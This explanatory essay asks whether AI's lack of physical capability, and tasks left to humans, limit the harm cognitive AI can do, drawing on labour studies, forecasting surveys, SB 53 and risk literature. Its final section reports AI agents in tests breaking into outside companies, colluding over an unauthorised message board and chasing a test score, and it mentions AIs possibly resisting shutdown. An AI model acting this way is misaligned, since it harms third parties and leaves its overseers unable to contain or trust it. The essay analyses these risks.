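# Do the lack of physical capability and a long tail of human-only tasks limit what cognitive AI can change?

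## Cognitive tasks, physical tasks and tasks left to humans

Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work this century but doubt that it will soon transform or endanger the world. Sceptics gave two reasons for such doubts in a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies forecasting, which brought them together with people more worried about AI. They argued that an AI would need strong physical capabilities, as well as cognitive ones, to have severe effects on the world. They also argued that a long tail of important tasks, meaning the rare or unusual ones that remain after machines have taken over the common ones, might still require people.

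Both arguments rest on dividing work into cognitive and physical, so we need a test that anyone can apply to a particular task. We can call a task cognitive if a person could do all of it through a computer, receiving information on a screen or through a headset and sending out text, speech, files or clicks. It is physical if any part of it requires someone to touch, carry, cut or stand beside something. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, draws nearly the same line when it defines remote work as work that someone can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection.

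Most occupations combine cognitive and physical tasks. A surgeon reads scans, decides whether to operate and plans the approach. A colleague in another city could do all of that from the same files, but could not open the abdomen. An electrician calculates the load on a circuit and works out from a customer's description which part has probably failed, but also pulls cable through walls. Nurses keep charts, check doses and answer telephone advice lines. They also turn patients in bed, find veins and notice by smell that a wound is infected. This last task is harder to classify because the judgement is mental, but it depends on a smell, so it fails the test for a cognitive task unless there is a sensor in the room.

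A remotely driven forklift is even harder to classify. The driver sits at a desk, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away, watches camera feeds and steers with a joystick. Everything passes through a computer, so the driving counts as cognitive. If the same driver sat in the cab of an ordinary forklift, the driving would count as physical, although the skill would hardly change. The classification therefore depends on whether the forklift has been fitted with cameras, motors and a radio link. Surgery likewise counts as cognitive when the surgeon operates from the console of a surgical robot. The tidiest treatment is to split the job in two. Steering is a cognitive task, but even an AI that could steer perfectly would still need a forklift, and the forklift is part of somebody's physical capability, meaning their ability to bring about intended changes in the material world.

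The forklift example also shows that a task can be cognitive in this sense without being intellectual. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are hard for machines, while some reasoning that people find hard is easy for machines. Steering a forklift through a cluttered aisle by video depends on perception and movement, so an AI that does very well on law exams and computer code might be poor at it. Evidence from documents and code therefore does not necessarily apply to everything a person can do from a desk.

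### How much work can be done through a computer

The best-known estimate comes from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when economists wanted to know how much of the economy could keep running under stay-at-home orders. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified every occupation in the United States and found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. Those jobs paid 46% of all wages, so their average wage was about 45% higher than that of the remaining jobs.

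No database recorded which jobs people could do at home, so the two economists used proxies from O*NET, a large occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They ruled out an occupation if its average worker used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week, or if most of its workers were outdoors every day. They then added employment counts for each occupation to calculate the share of jobs that could be done at home. Ruling occupations out in this way tends to leave doubtful cases in the total, and Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that the two economists regard their figure of 37% as an upper bound. The same article cites census data showing that just over 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic, so most of the jobs that could be done at home were still done in the office.

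Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, classified individual tasks instead of whole occupations. He had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o label every job task in O*NET as remote or not, based on its description, and he checked a small random sample by hand. The model labeled about 34% of tasks as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in only 18%.

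Barnett acknowledged that these percentages are hard to reconcile with Dingel and Neiman's. He said their 2020 estimate was meant for the pandemic, which lowered the standard so that a doctor's video call was good enough in April 2020, whereas he wanted to know which tasks an AI with control of a computer might soon take over. The gap probably also arises because Barnett's 13% is a share of job titles, while the 37% is a share of jobs. A rare trade weighs as much as a common one in a count of titles, so office work, which employs many people under a few titles, counts for less in Barnett's figure.

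All five central tasks can be done remotely in 13% of occupations. If remote tasks were spread randomly across occupations, that share would be less than 0.5% (0.34 to the fifth power), so remote tasks are clearly concentrated in desk jobs. Yet in nearly nine in ten occupations, at least one of the five central tasks requires someone on site, so an AI confined to computers would mostly take over parts of jobs.

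Neither estimate measures how much output depends on remote work. In a summary for the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Dingel and Neiman warned that jobs that can be done at home and jobs that can't are likely to depend on each other, so a share of jobs does not translate directly into a share of output. Both estimates are also for the United States. When they applied their classification to 85 other countries, poorer economies had a lower share of jobs that can be done at home, so the same cognitive AI would apply to a smaller share of the work in a poor country than in a rich one.

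### Four reasons a task stays with people

Whether a task can be done on a computer does not by itself determine whether or for how long people will keep doing it. Tasks stay with people for four different reasons, which arguments about a "long tail" of human work often conflate.

Some tasks are left to humans because no machine can do them at any price. Rewiring an old house, with undocumented cables behind uneven plaster, is a reasonable example. Machines can take over this kind of task only through technical progress, such as better models, robotic hands or sensors.

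Sometimes a machine can do the work but a person is cheaper. Suppose a robot folds a load of hotel laundry for 12 dollars and a worker does it for 3. The hotel keeps the worker until the robot's price falls or wages rise enough to make the robot cheaper. Displaced workers who accept lower pay may also regain a task that machines had taken.

Law and liability reserve other tasks for humans. A court needs human jurors, many countries require a licensed doctor's name on a prescription, and an insurer may want someone it can hold responsible to sign off on a bridge. Legislators, regulators, judges and insurers decide when to allow machines to do these tasks. They may do so years after machines have become good enough, or never, and legislators can also pass a law that returns an automated task to people.

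Some tasks are also left to humans because customers want a person to do them. Patients value a bedside nurse partly because the nurse is human, and people pay to watch a pianist play pieces that a loudspeaker can reproduce well. This reason weakens if tastes change or if the human version becomes so expensive that few will pay for it, and it doesn't apply where customers cannot tell human work from a machine's.

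Only the first reason concerns what machines can do. In the other three cases a machine can already do the task, but it costs too much, isn't permitted or has no willing buyer. Cost is closely tied to capability, because engineers make machines cheaper by making them better, and for an ordinary firm a robot at a thousand times the going wage might as well not exist. But a buyer who wants one result very badly, such as a government at war or a criminal group with a single target, may pay fifty times the market wage for a job that no hotel would automate at that price.

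This is why the four reasons need to be kept separate when discussing danger rather than growth. Cost, law and taste constrain actors who look for the cheapest method, obey the rules and have customers to please, which describes most of the economy. They constrain a determined attacker, or an AI system acting outside its instructions, much less. Law still hinders an attacker through locked doors, licences for dangerous materials and the police, but not through rules that only a qualified person may perform a task. So a long list of tasks that people still do in, say, 2045 could be good evidence of slow economic change but poor evidence of safety, depending on why people still do them.

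### What "95% of domains" can mean

In its 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The 95% figure depends on three choices that the definition does not specify.

The number of domains in which an AI surpasses people cognitively depends on what counts as a domain. If a list divides software work into forty specialities but has a single entry for nursing, an AI that is good at software scores far higher than it would on a list with one entry for software and forty for nursing. The number also depends on what it means to surpass people cognitively in a domain such as plumbing. An AI might diagnose leaks better than any plumber without ever having fixed one. On a literal reading, such a system could pass in every domain without performing any physical tasks.

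The remaining choice is the weight. A percentage of domains, or of tasks, is a count, and a count has no fixed relation to money. Imagine an economy that spends 1,000 billion dollars a year on exactly 100 tasks. Machines take over 95 of them. How much the last five matter depends on what they cost at the start:

| Share of spending on the five human tasks | Spending on them | Average per human task | Average per automated task |
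|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 billion | $4 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 5% | $50 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 40% | $400 billion | $80 billion | $6.3 billion |

If machines now do the other 95 tasks for free, and people go on buying the same goods at the same wages, the yearly bill falls to 20 billion dollars in the top row, 50 billion in the middle and 400 billion at the bottom. The same goods become 50, 20 and 2.5 times cheaper, respectively, yet all three economies are "95% automated". Actual spending would shift as prices changed, which growth models have to allow for, but even before that shift the largest bill is twenty times the smallest.

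The 40% row is plausible. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people cannot do entirely from home account for 54% of American wages. That overstates the physical part, because those jobs include plenty of desk work, but a short list of tasks such as care, building, repair, transport and cooking could easily account for a large share of all spending. Barnett's 34% also raises the problem that a count of tasks may not match their share of the economy. It is a share of the tasks listed in a database, but he used it as the starting share of work when he estimated the economic effect of automating remote work.

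Survey respondents who are asked how much of their work AI could do have to decide for themselves how to weight each task. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that over half of the staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey, think AI will be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Much of that gap must come from differences in their jobs and their views of AI. Still, a nurse would get one percentage by counting tasks on a list and another by adding up the hours of a shift.

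### Where forecasters draw the line

The definitions used in forecasts of human-level AI reflect all of these choices, and the forecast dates vary with them. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its October 2023 survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. It used two definitions of human-level performance. High-level machine intelligence is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour when the same holds for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

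AI Impacts published its next survey round in September 2026, based on answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the new dates as 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for all occupations. Both dates are earlier than in the previous round, but they are still 56 years apart. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and the survey team thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew its list from.

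Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, runs two questions of its own. The question on "weakly general AI" involves only tests that a system takes on a screen, among them a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The question on the first general AI system adds harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and it also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. In the list of AGI questions on Metaculus as it stood on July 26, 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the general system. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches people across the board, and every forecaster defines it a little differently.)

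The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports forecasts from a standing panel of experts, using a definition of AGI that leaves out most physical work. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047 on the same condition.

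| Question | Physical work included? | Conditions on cost and use | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues | Yes, every task | Cheaper than people; adoption set aside | 2047 (2042 in the next round) |
| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | Yes, every occupation | Cheaper than people; adoption set aside | 2116 (2098 in the next round) |
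| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | No | None | August 2028 |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | One robot test | None | October 2032 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute experts | No | On sale, at up to five times the human cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

Only the 2050 date is conditional on arrival before 2100. Taken at face value, the panel's medians give an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and, if that happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. The overall chance is then about 40% by 2050 and about 60% by 2065, so it would reach 50% somewhere between those years.

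The cost conditions also determine which human-only tasks a forecast date covers. An AI that cost four times a human wage would satisfy the institute's definition, but most employers would still hire people. Grace and colleagues required machines to be cheaper than human workers, but told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption and to ignore aspects of work where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service. If respondents followed these instructions, their late date for full automation does not reflect slow adoption or customers' preference for people. "Full automation of labour" in this sense could therefore arrive with millions of people still at work.

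The definitions behind the 2047 and 2116 dates both include physical work, since "every task" covers wiring a house and "every occupation" covers electricians. The seven decades between them therefore can't simply be read as the time robots will need to catch up with software. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation is left. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising for this reason, and they do not know what causes it. They suggest that it may be a framing effect, or that respondents may have seen the two events as less closely connected than the definitions imply.

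They point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation version, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last. Having just thought about a job that is very hard to automate may well have changed their answers.

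Other results in the same survey show that wording alone can change forecasts substantially. The researchers asked half the respondents for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the resulting forecast was 17 years away. They asked the other half for the probability at given years, and the forecast was 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. The gap between tasks and occupations has also varied widely, from 75 years in the 2016 survey to 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest round. If the gap reflected a stable belief about the difficulty of robotics, it would not normally change by 35 years between one survey and the next. It also depends on the chosen probability. In 2023, the dates for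 a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart.

Physical work may still have influenced the answers. Perhaps respondents pictured computer work when asked about "tasks" and manual work when asked about "occupations". The forecasts for single milestones give this idea only modest support. Respondents expected AI to wire a house and perform surgery relatively late, but they also gave late dates for proving publishable theorems, solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics and doing the job of an AI researcher. They expected it to fold laundry and drive trucks much earlier. So in 2023 these researchers did not consistently expect physical work to be harder to automate than cognitive work, and their late dates for mathematics look more outdated today than those for physical tasks.

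The physical explanation looks even weaker when the sources are compared. The institute's experts left out physical occupations and arrived at 2050, while AI Impacts' respondents had to include every physical task and arrived at 2042. The Metaculus definition requires a working robot, and forecasters there expect it to be met by 2032. If physical work drove the dates, the forecasts that include it should be later. However, the groups and thresholds also differ. "Every occupation at the 90th percentile" is a severe standard, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Metaculus seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI. It also says a system could meet the Metaculus definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because the definition does not test for long stretches of independent work. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave only a 25%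 chance of it being met by 2048.

The Metaculus pair comes closest to isolating physical work, because only one of the two questions includes a robotics test. But that question, the general one, also adds harder conversation, knowledge and programming tests, so the four years between the medians are not a clean measure of how far robotics lags. Because the general system must pass the robot assembly test, consistent forecasters must give at least even odds that a robot will pass it by October 2032. Passing requires only that one system assemble one model car, which is far short of doing an electrician's weekly work.

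*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an AI Impacts reanalysis that merges the task and occupation answers into a single estimate, found that people report the high-level machine intelligence date far more often than the full automation date. Readers who see only the earlier date will think AI researchers are more confident of rapid change than their combined answers suggest. Quoting only the later date, 2098, can mislead in the other direction, because readers may take it as a considered estimate of when robots will be able to do every trade. A survey could measure the effect of physical tasks more cleanly by asking the same forecasters one question twice, once with physical tasks and once without, and changing nothing else.

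## Whether severe harm requires physical capability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* summarises eight weeks of argument in spring 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The median sceptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 88%. But their final forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in the same period were 0.12% and 20% respectively. Some of the sceptics argued that an AI would need strong physical capabilities, as well as cognitive ones, to have severe negative effects on the world.

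"Severe negative effects" could mean anything from a bank losing its records to everyone dying, and these outcomes have very different physical requirements. The forecasts of 0.12% and 20% cover only existential catastrophes. The institute defined these as events in which humanity went extinct, or in which, for a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below 1 million. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt over two centuries.

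The institute also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median worried participant said 32% and the median sceptic 1%. The worried group's figure is 1.6 times its figure for existential catastrophe, while the sceptics' is about eight times theirs. These are medians of 11 people, so the ratios are rough, but the sceptics seem to see a large gap between killing most people and killing the rest, which is where physical obstacles should matter most. Those obstacles can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because the groups also differ widely on the chance that AI kills most people.

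### A legal threshold and four grades of harm

California's Senate Bill 53 gives one possible threshold for severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

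The text of the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by its size and its cause. The risk must be that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

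- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

None of these routes requires a robot. A person who gets expert help with a weapon does the physical work, and a cyberattack runs on computers that other people own. The law also defines property as "tangible or intangible", so an incident could pass the billion-dollar mark without damaging any physical object.

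The threshold is low for a disaster. One bad train crash can seriously injure 51 people. The American economy produces roughly 30 trillion dollars a year, so 1 billion dollars is about 18 minutes of output, although a court might not treat lost output as lost property. Passing the threshold therefore shows only that an event falls somewhere in the range described below.

| Grade of harm | What has to happen in the material world | Could machines and people already in place do it? |
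|---|---|---|
| Large financial or data loss | Very little beyond computers running | Yes |
| Mass casualties | A weapon, toxin or pathogen reaches people, or they lose power, water or medical care | Yes for dozens or hundreds of victims; disputed for billions |
| Extinction | Something kills every group of people, including the most remote | Disputed |
| Lasting control over resources | Someone or something keeps enforcing decisions about land, energy and factories | Yes, for as long as people go along with it |

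Lasting control is a separate grade because it need not involve any deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes permanent human disempowerment from both extinction and the collapse of civilisation.

An attacker doesn't need physical capability of its own to cause severe financial loss. In June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies worldwide, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House assessment put the damage at more than 10 billion dollars, ten times California's threshold. The American and British governments attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. The attackers were people, but they did everything through computers, so all their work was cognitive in the sense used here.

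### Machines and people already in place

In one sense every lethal attack requires physical capability, because people die only when something physical happens to them. But that is also true of attacks by humans, so it isn't a limit specific to AI. The sceptics' premise supports their conclusion only if severe harm requires the AI to have its own machines, or at least something that an AI would find hard to get.

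Electricity networks show that attackers can cause harm with equipment they don't own. In December 2015 attackers took remote control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut the power to about 225,000 customers. The distributors had already bought and installed the circuit breakers and connected them to computers, so the attackers only had to reach the controls. An intruder could take over a remotely driven forklift in the same way.

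The Ukrainian case also supports the sceptics, because staff restored power within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A power cut of a few hours kills few people, if any, while one that lasts for weeks in winter could kill a great many. To make an outage last that long, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace or keep repair crews from working, and doing this through other people's machines is much harder than using them to cut the power in the first place.

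When weapons are already in place, the main barrier to severe harm may be the decision to use them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an episode from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American warships were dropping small depth charges near a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo. Launching the torpedo required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and both gave it. By chance, the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, was also on board, and he talked the captain into waiting for orders from Moscow.

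That submarine carried everything physically needed for a nuclear attack, and one man's refusal prevented it. Refusing to launch is a human-only task because military rules reserve it for people. A long tail of human-only tasks protects the world in this way only if it includes the right tasks and the people doing them have good information. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that an arms race will push militaries to hand such decisions to machines, and that an accident could then escalate before anyone could step in. An AI might also deceive or persuade the people in charge, which would take no machinery. Armed forces go to great lengths to isolate the systems that control nuclear weapons, and none of this shows that an AI could launch one, but more robots would not obviously bring it closer to doing so.

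People are the other kind of physical capability already in place. In March 1995, it took only five members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, carrying bags of a liquid nerve agent, to attack the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, more than a hundred times the number of victims specified in the California law. But the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world and had its own chemists and laboratories, so a sceptic can fairly cite the 13 deaths as evidence that even a group with that aim and those resources can struggle to cause mass death.

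### Why killing everyone is harder than killing many

The sceptics' case is strongest for extinction. One of the main sources of disagreement listed by the Forecasting Research Institute is whether killing all humans would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. It might, partly because the world has about 8 billion people, so an attack that killed 99.9% of them would leave 8 million survivors. To bring the population below the institute's limit of 1 million, an attack would have to kill more than 7,999 of every 8,000 people, and the population would then have to stay below 1 million for a million years.

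The last survivors would also be the hardest people to kill. They would be on remote islands, in high valleys, at polar stations or already at sea, and many would have little contact with the networks through which an AI might act. A pathogen that needs human contact spreads less well as the population thins, and survivors who know about it can hide. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the Black Death as the deadliest event in history. They estimate that it killed a share of humanity equivalent to 4 billion people today, which would still leave about half the world alive.

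AI's need for upkeep is another obstacle to severe harm. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper that breaks down arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, records one speaker's argument that a collapse of civilisation caused by AI would not end the human species. The speaker argues that current and near-future AI systems cannot maintain or reproduce themselves without human infrastructure, and that superintelligence will probably arrive before that changes. If civilisation collapsed, on this view, these systems would stop working while some humans survived.

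This argument is only against human extinction, and AI could still bring down civilisation even if it is correct. It also doesn't apply to a human attacker who doesn't care whether the AI survives, or to a system that fails to foresee the consequences of its own actions. An AI's dependence on human labour may affect its ability to hold lasting power quite differently from its ability to carry out a single act of destruction.

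In the same paper, the speaker argues against scenarios in which a runaway AI takes over a large part of the planet's resources. The speaker says that Earth does not have enough energy and materials for this to be physically possible, and that a system that destroys its own surroundings destroys itself. This argument may work against those scenarios, but it has little bearing on a pathogen or a war, because neither needs much energy from the party that starts it.

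Finally, defenders can isolate a network, switch off a data centre or go back to manual control, as the Ukrainian engineers did. Hendrycks and colleagues give several reasons why shutting down a dangerous AI may be harder than it sounds. The harm may unfold too fast. Societies may come to rely on AI for essential work, such as running energy grids, and lose the skills to do without it. Users may resist a shutdown, much as people have kept Bitcoin and illegal websites running, and criminals who control their own copies will not switch them off when asked. Some AIs might also resist shutdown, or countries might grant them rights.

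AI rights may one day complicate disconnection, but they would hardly stop a government from cutting the power during an attack. Dependence is a more serious problem, because it makes disconnection harmful in the same places where an attack would hurt most. A hospital that can no longer run on paper will hesitate to disconnect its computers, which gives the attacker time.

Disconnecting an AI can end an attack that needs continuous access to computers, but it can't recall a pathogen that has been released or a missile that has been launched. Hendrycks and colleagues note that omicron, a variant of Covid-19, infected one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its detection. If an AI had helped to design such a virus, switching the AI off even on the first day of the outbreak would not have stopped the virus from spreading.

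### Whether a few capabilities are enough

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AIs "only need a few specific capabilities to cause catastrophe", in response to people who often cite tasks that machines still do badly as a reason not to worry. An AI that could hack computer systems or create bioweapons would be dangerous even if it could not iron a shirt. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could become a source of existential risk without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence.

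This is a convincing reply to the long-tail argument. Economic output depends on a very wide range of tasks, so it matters how many of them machines can do. But the danger from a machine depends more on its most dangerous skills, and how many other tasks it can't do is almost irrelevant. For example, an AI might be able to cripple a bank even if it can't fold laundry.

It is a weaker reply to the claim about physical capability, because its two examples, hacking and creating a bioweapon, are not alike. Hacking is entirely cognitive, whereas creating a bioweapon is a long project that mixes cognitive and physical tasks, and an AI confined to computers could do only the cognitive ones. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. But these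 were designs for molecules that nobody had made, and knowing a molecule's design is not enough to produce, store or deliver it.

The same overview cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. It argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to this number, so AI assistants that multiplied the number would multiply the risk by the same factor. That would follow if lack of skill were the only obstacle. But almost all of those 30,000 people have no wish to kill anyone, and a would-be attacker also needs equipment, materials, time and secrecy. If one of these is the main obstacle, a tenfold increase in people with the knowledge will produce much less than a tenfold increase in attacks.

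*Why They Disagree* records the opposite view. It holds that language models add nothing meaningful to what ordinary sources provide, that weapons work requires practical expertise an AI can't supply, and that capable groups avoid biological weapons because they could not protect themselves and because international bans forbid them. California's law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. If the sceptic were right about ordinary sources, much of the advice people fear would fall outside the legal definition.

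That step is also the most likely to go out of date, because it describes what models could do at a particular time. The step about practical expertise should last longer, though not permanently. It depends on whether an AI can guide an unskilled person through laboratory work, which experiments can test. The remark about self-protection applies to states and to groups with something to lose. The risk of harming itself would not have deterred Aum Shinrikyo, and it wouldn't deter an AI, which cannot fall ill.

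Hendrycks and his co-authors show that an AI does not need a wide range of abilities to be dangerous. But their account of mass casualties still relies on people or existing machines to do the physical work. The size of the danger therefore depends on how easily an AI, or a person using one, can get that work done.

### Why weak links may speed up the harm

Many economists doubt an AI boom because production is a chain of tasks, and a weak link, a task that nobody can do well or easily replace, holds back the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) starts from the same observation and argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because damaging a single link can do great harm.

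Jones's standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger. It exploded in 1986 after rubber seals between two parts became brittle in record cold and leaked, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. Covid-19 supply problems, another of his examples, were similar because a firm with 99% of its components still cannot ship the product.

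Suppose production passes through 20 links in a row, each able to handle 100 units a day. In slides for a May 2026 talk at Stanford, Jones remarks that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong may have only modest effects. In this simple chain it has no effect, because the other three links still limit output to 100 units. Output rises only if every link is strengthened, but cutting any one link to 10 units is enough to reduce output to 10.

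Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, according to Jones, so even an infinite supply would make the country only about 2% richer. Yet if all software stopped working, the loss would be far greater than 2%, because payments, power grids, hospitals and warehouses depend on it. An AI that is superb at software and poor at everything else might therefore do little for growth and still be very dangerous if used maliciously. Jones names the financial system and a virology laboratory as possible targets. His slides also mention Mythos, an Anthropic model, in connection with harms that could come quickly.

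The argument is plausible, but it doesn't account for how long the damage would last. People repair broken links, draw on stocks and find substitutes. An attack that halted the entire American economy for a week would cost just under 2% of a year's output, even if firms never made up any of the lost production. That is more than $500 billion, about as much as the country would gain each year from Jones's infinite software, but the loss would occur only once. To cause lasting damage, an attacker would have to break weak links faster than people could repair them, or set off harm that continues by itself, such as a bank run, a war or an epidemic.

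His two targets also differ in how much physical action the harm requires. An attack on the financial system could cause huge losses without any. Breaking into a virology laboratory's computers might expose dangerous data or let the attacker tamper with safety equipment, but people would fall ill only if infectious material left the building or someone made it elsewhere.

Defenders also have an advantage, because an attack is itself a chain of tasks. Attackers can choose any target, but they must then complete every step needed to reach it, and a single failure can expose the whole attempt. A model that is very good at finding flaws in code might still fail at a later step. To know how far AI shifts the balance between attackers and defenders, we therefore have to look at whether it can complete long attacks from start to finish.

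The question matters even to those who think that extinction is nearly impossible. Jones calculates that if society values a life at 10 million dollars, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. The sceptics' own estimate is a 1% chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity. That gives each person at least a 0.6% risk of death, and by the same method, removing it would be worth at least 60,000 dollars per person. Jones warns that his calculation does not show how effective the spending would be. One sceptic in the institute's study similarly wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

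### What AI systems did to computer networks in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has directly measured whether AI systems can complete a long cyberattack. It uses a simulated computer network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. In one round of tests, an AI system completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In a later round, 6 of 10 attempts succeeded.

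If the steps were independent and the system had only one try at each, finishing 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and 6 times in 10 would require about 98.4%. That small gain per step would double the success rate for the whole attack, so an AI can go from usually failing to usually succeeding without an obvious improvement in skill. Real steps are not independent, and an AI that fails at one can often try something else. Ten attempts are also too few to rule out that chance explains much of the difference between the two rounds. But even the lower rate should worry a defender. If earlier failures go unnoticed, someone who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

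Defenders of real networks can notice an attack, and an incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how well they do. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company found on July 20 that the attackers had probably been its own agents, which it had been running in a test of their hacking skills, and then moved to contain them.

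METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated separately and published its findings the same month. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

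The incident weakens the argument that defenders can simply disconnect a dangerous system. OpenAI could have disconnected the system at any time, but it didn't realise that it should until a week after the attack ended. The incident also shows that AI can cause harm without a harmful aim, since hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers in pursuit of a test score.

Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own at the end of July. Three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. As at OpenAI, the attacks began in tests that were meant to stay contained, and the public didn't learn of them for months.

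These accounts describe unauthorised access, which is much less serious than mass harm. An intruder in a hospital's network has not hurt anyone until records disappear or equipment fails, and by then staff may have found another way to treat their patients. The incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can get into systems they aren't authorised to use, sometimes when nobody has asked them to. But neither Hugging Face's servers nor 15 computers running a bad software package control anything on which many lives depend, so the incidents are weak evidence about casualties. The Ukrainian power cut, which people carried out, is still a better guide to attacks on physical infrastructure.

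California's reporting rules may not do much to fill the gap. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, developers must report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurts nobody and does little damage would have to be reported only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, and did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The state will publish anonymised summaries of the reported incidents every year from 2027, but these could understate how often AI agents break into other people's systems, because the law leaves out many near misses.

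The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study said in 2023 that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would move them more than theoretical arguments. The questions that mattered most to them concerned lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. The break-ins of 2026 demonstrated hacking, not lethal technology, and METR's explanation of the largest one does not resemble a bid for power. In the institute's example of how much a good forecasting question could inform a sceptic, someone who starts at a 1% risk of existential catastrophe moves to 3.37% if the worrying result occurs and to 0.41% if it does not. A sceptic who reasoned like that could take the 2026 incidents seriously, expect more frequent and more damaging ones, and still think extinction very unlikely.

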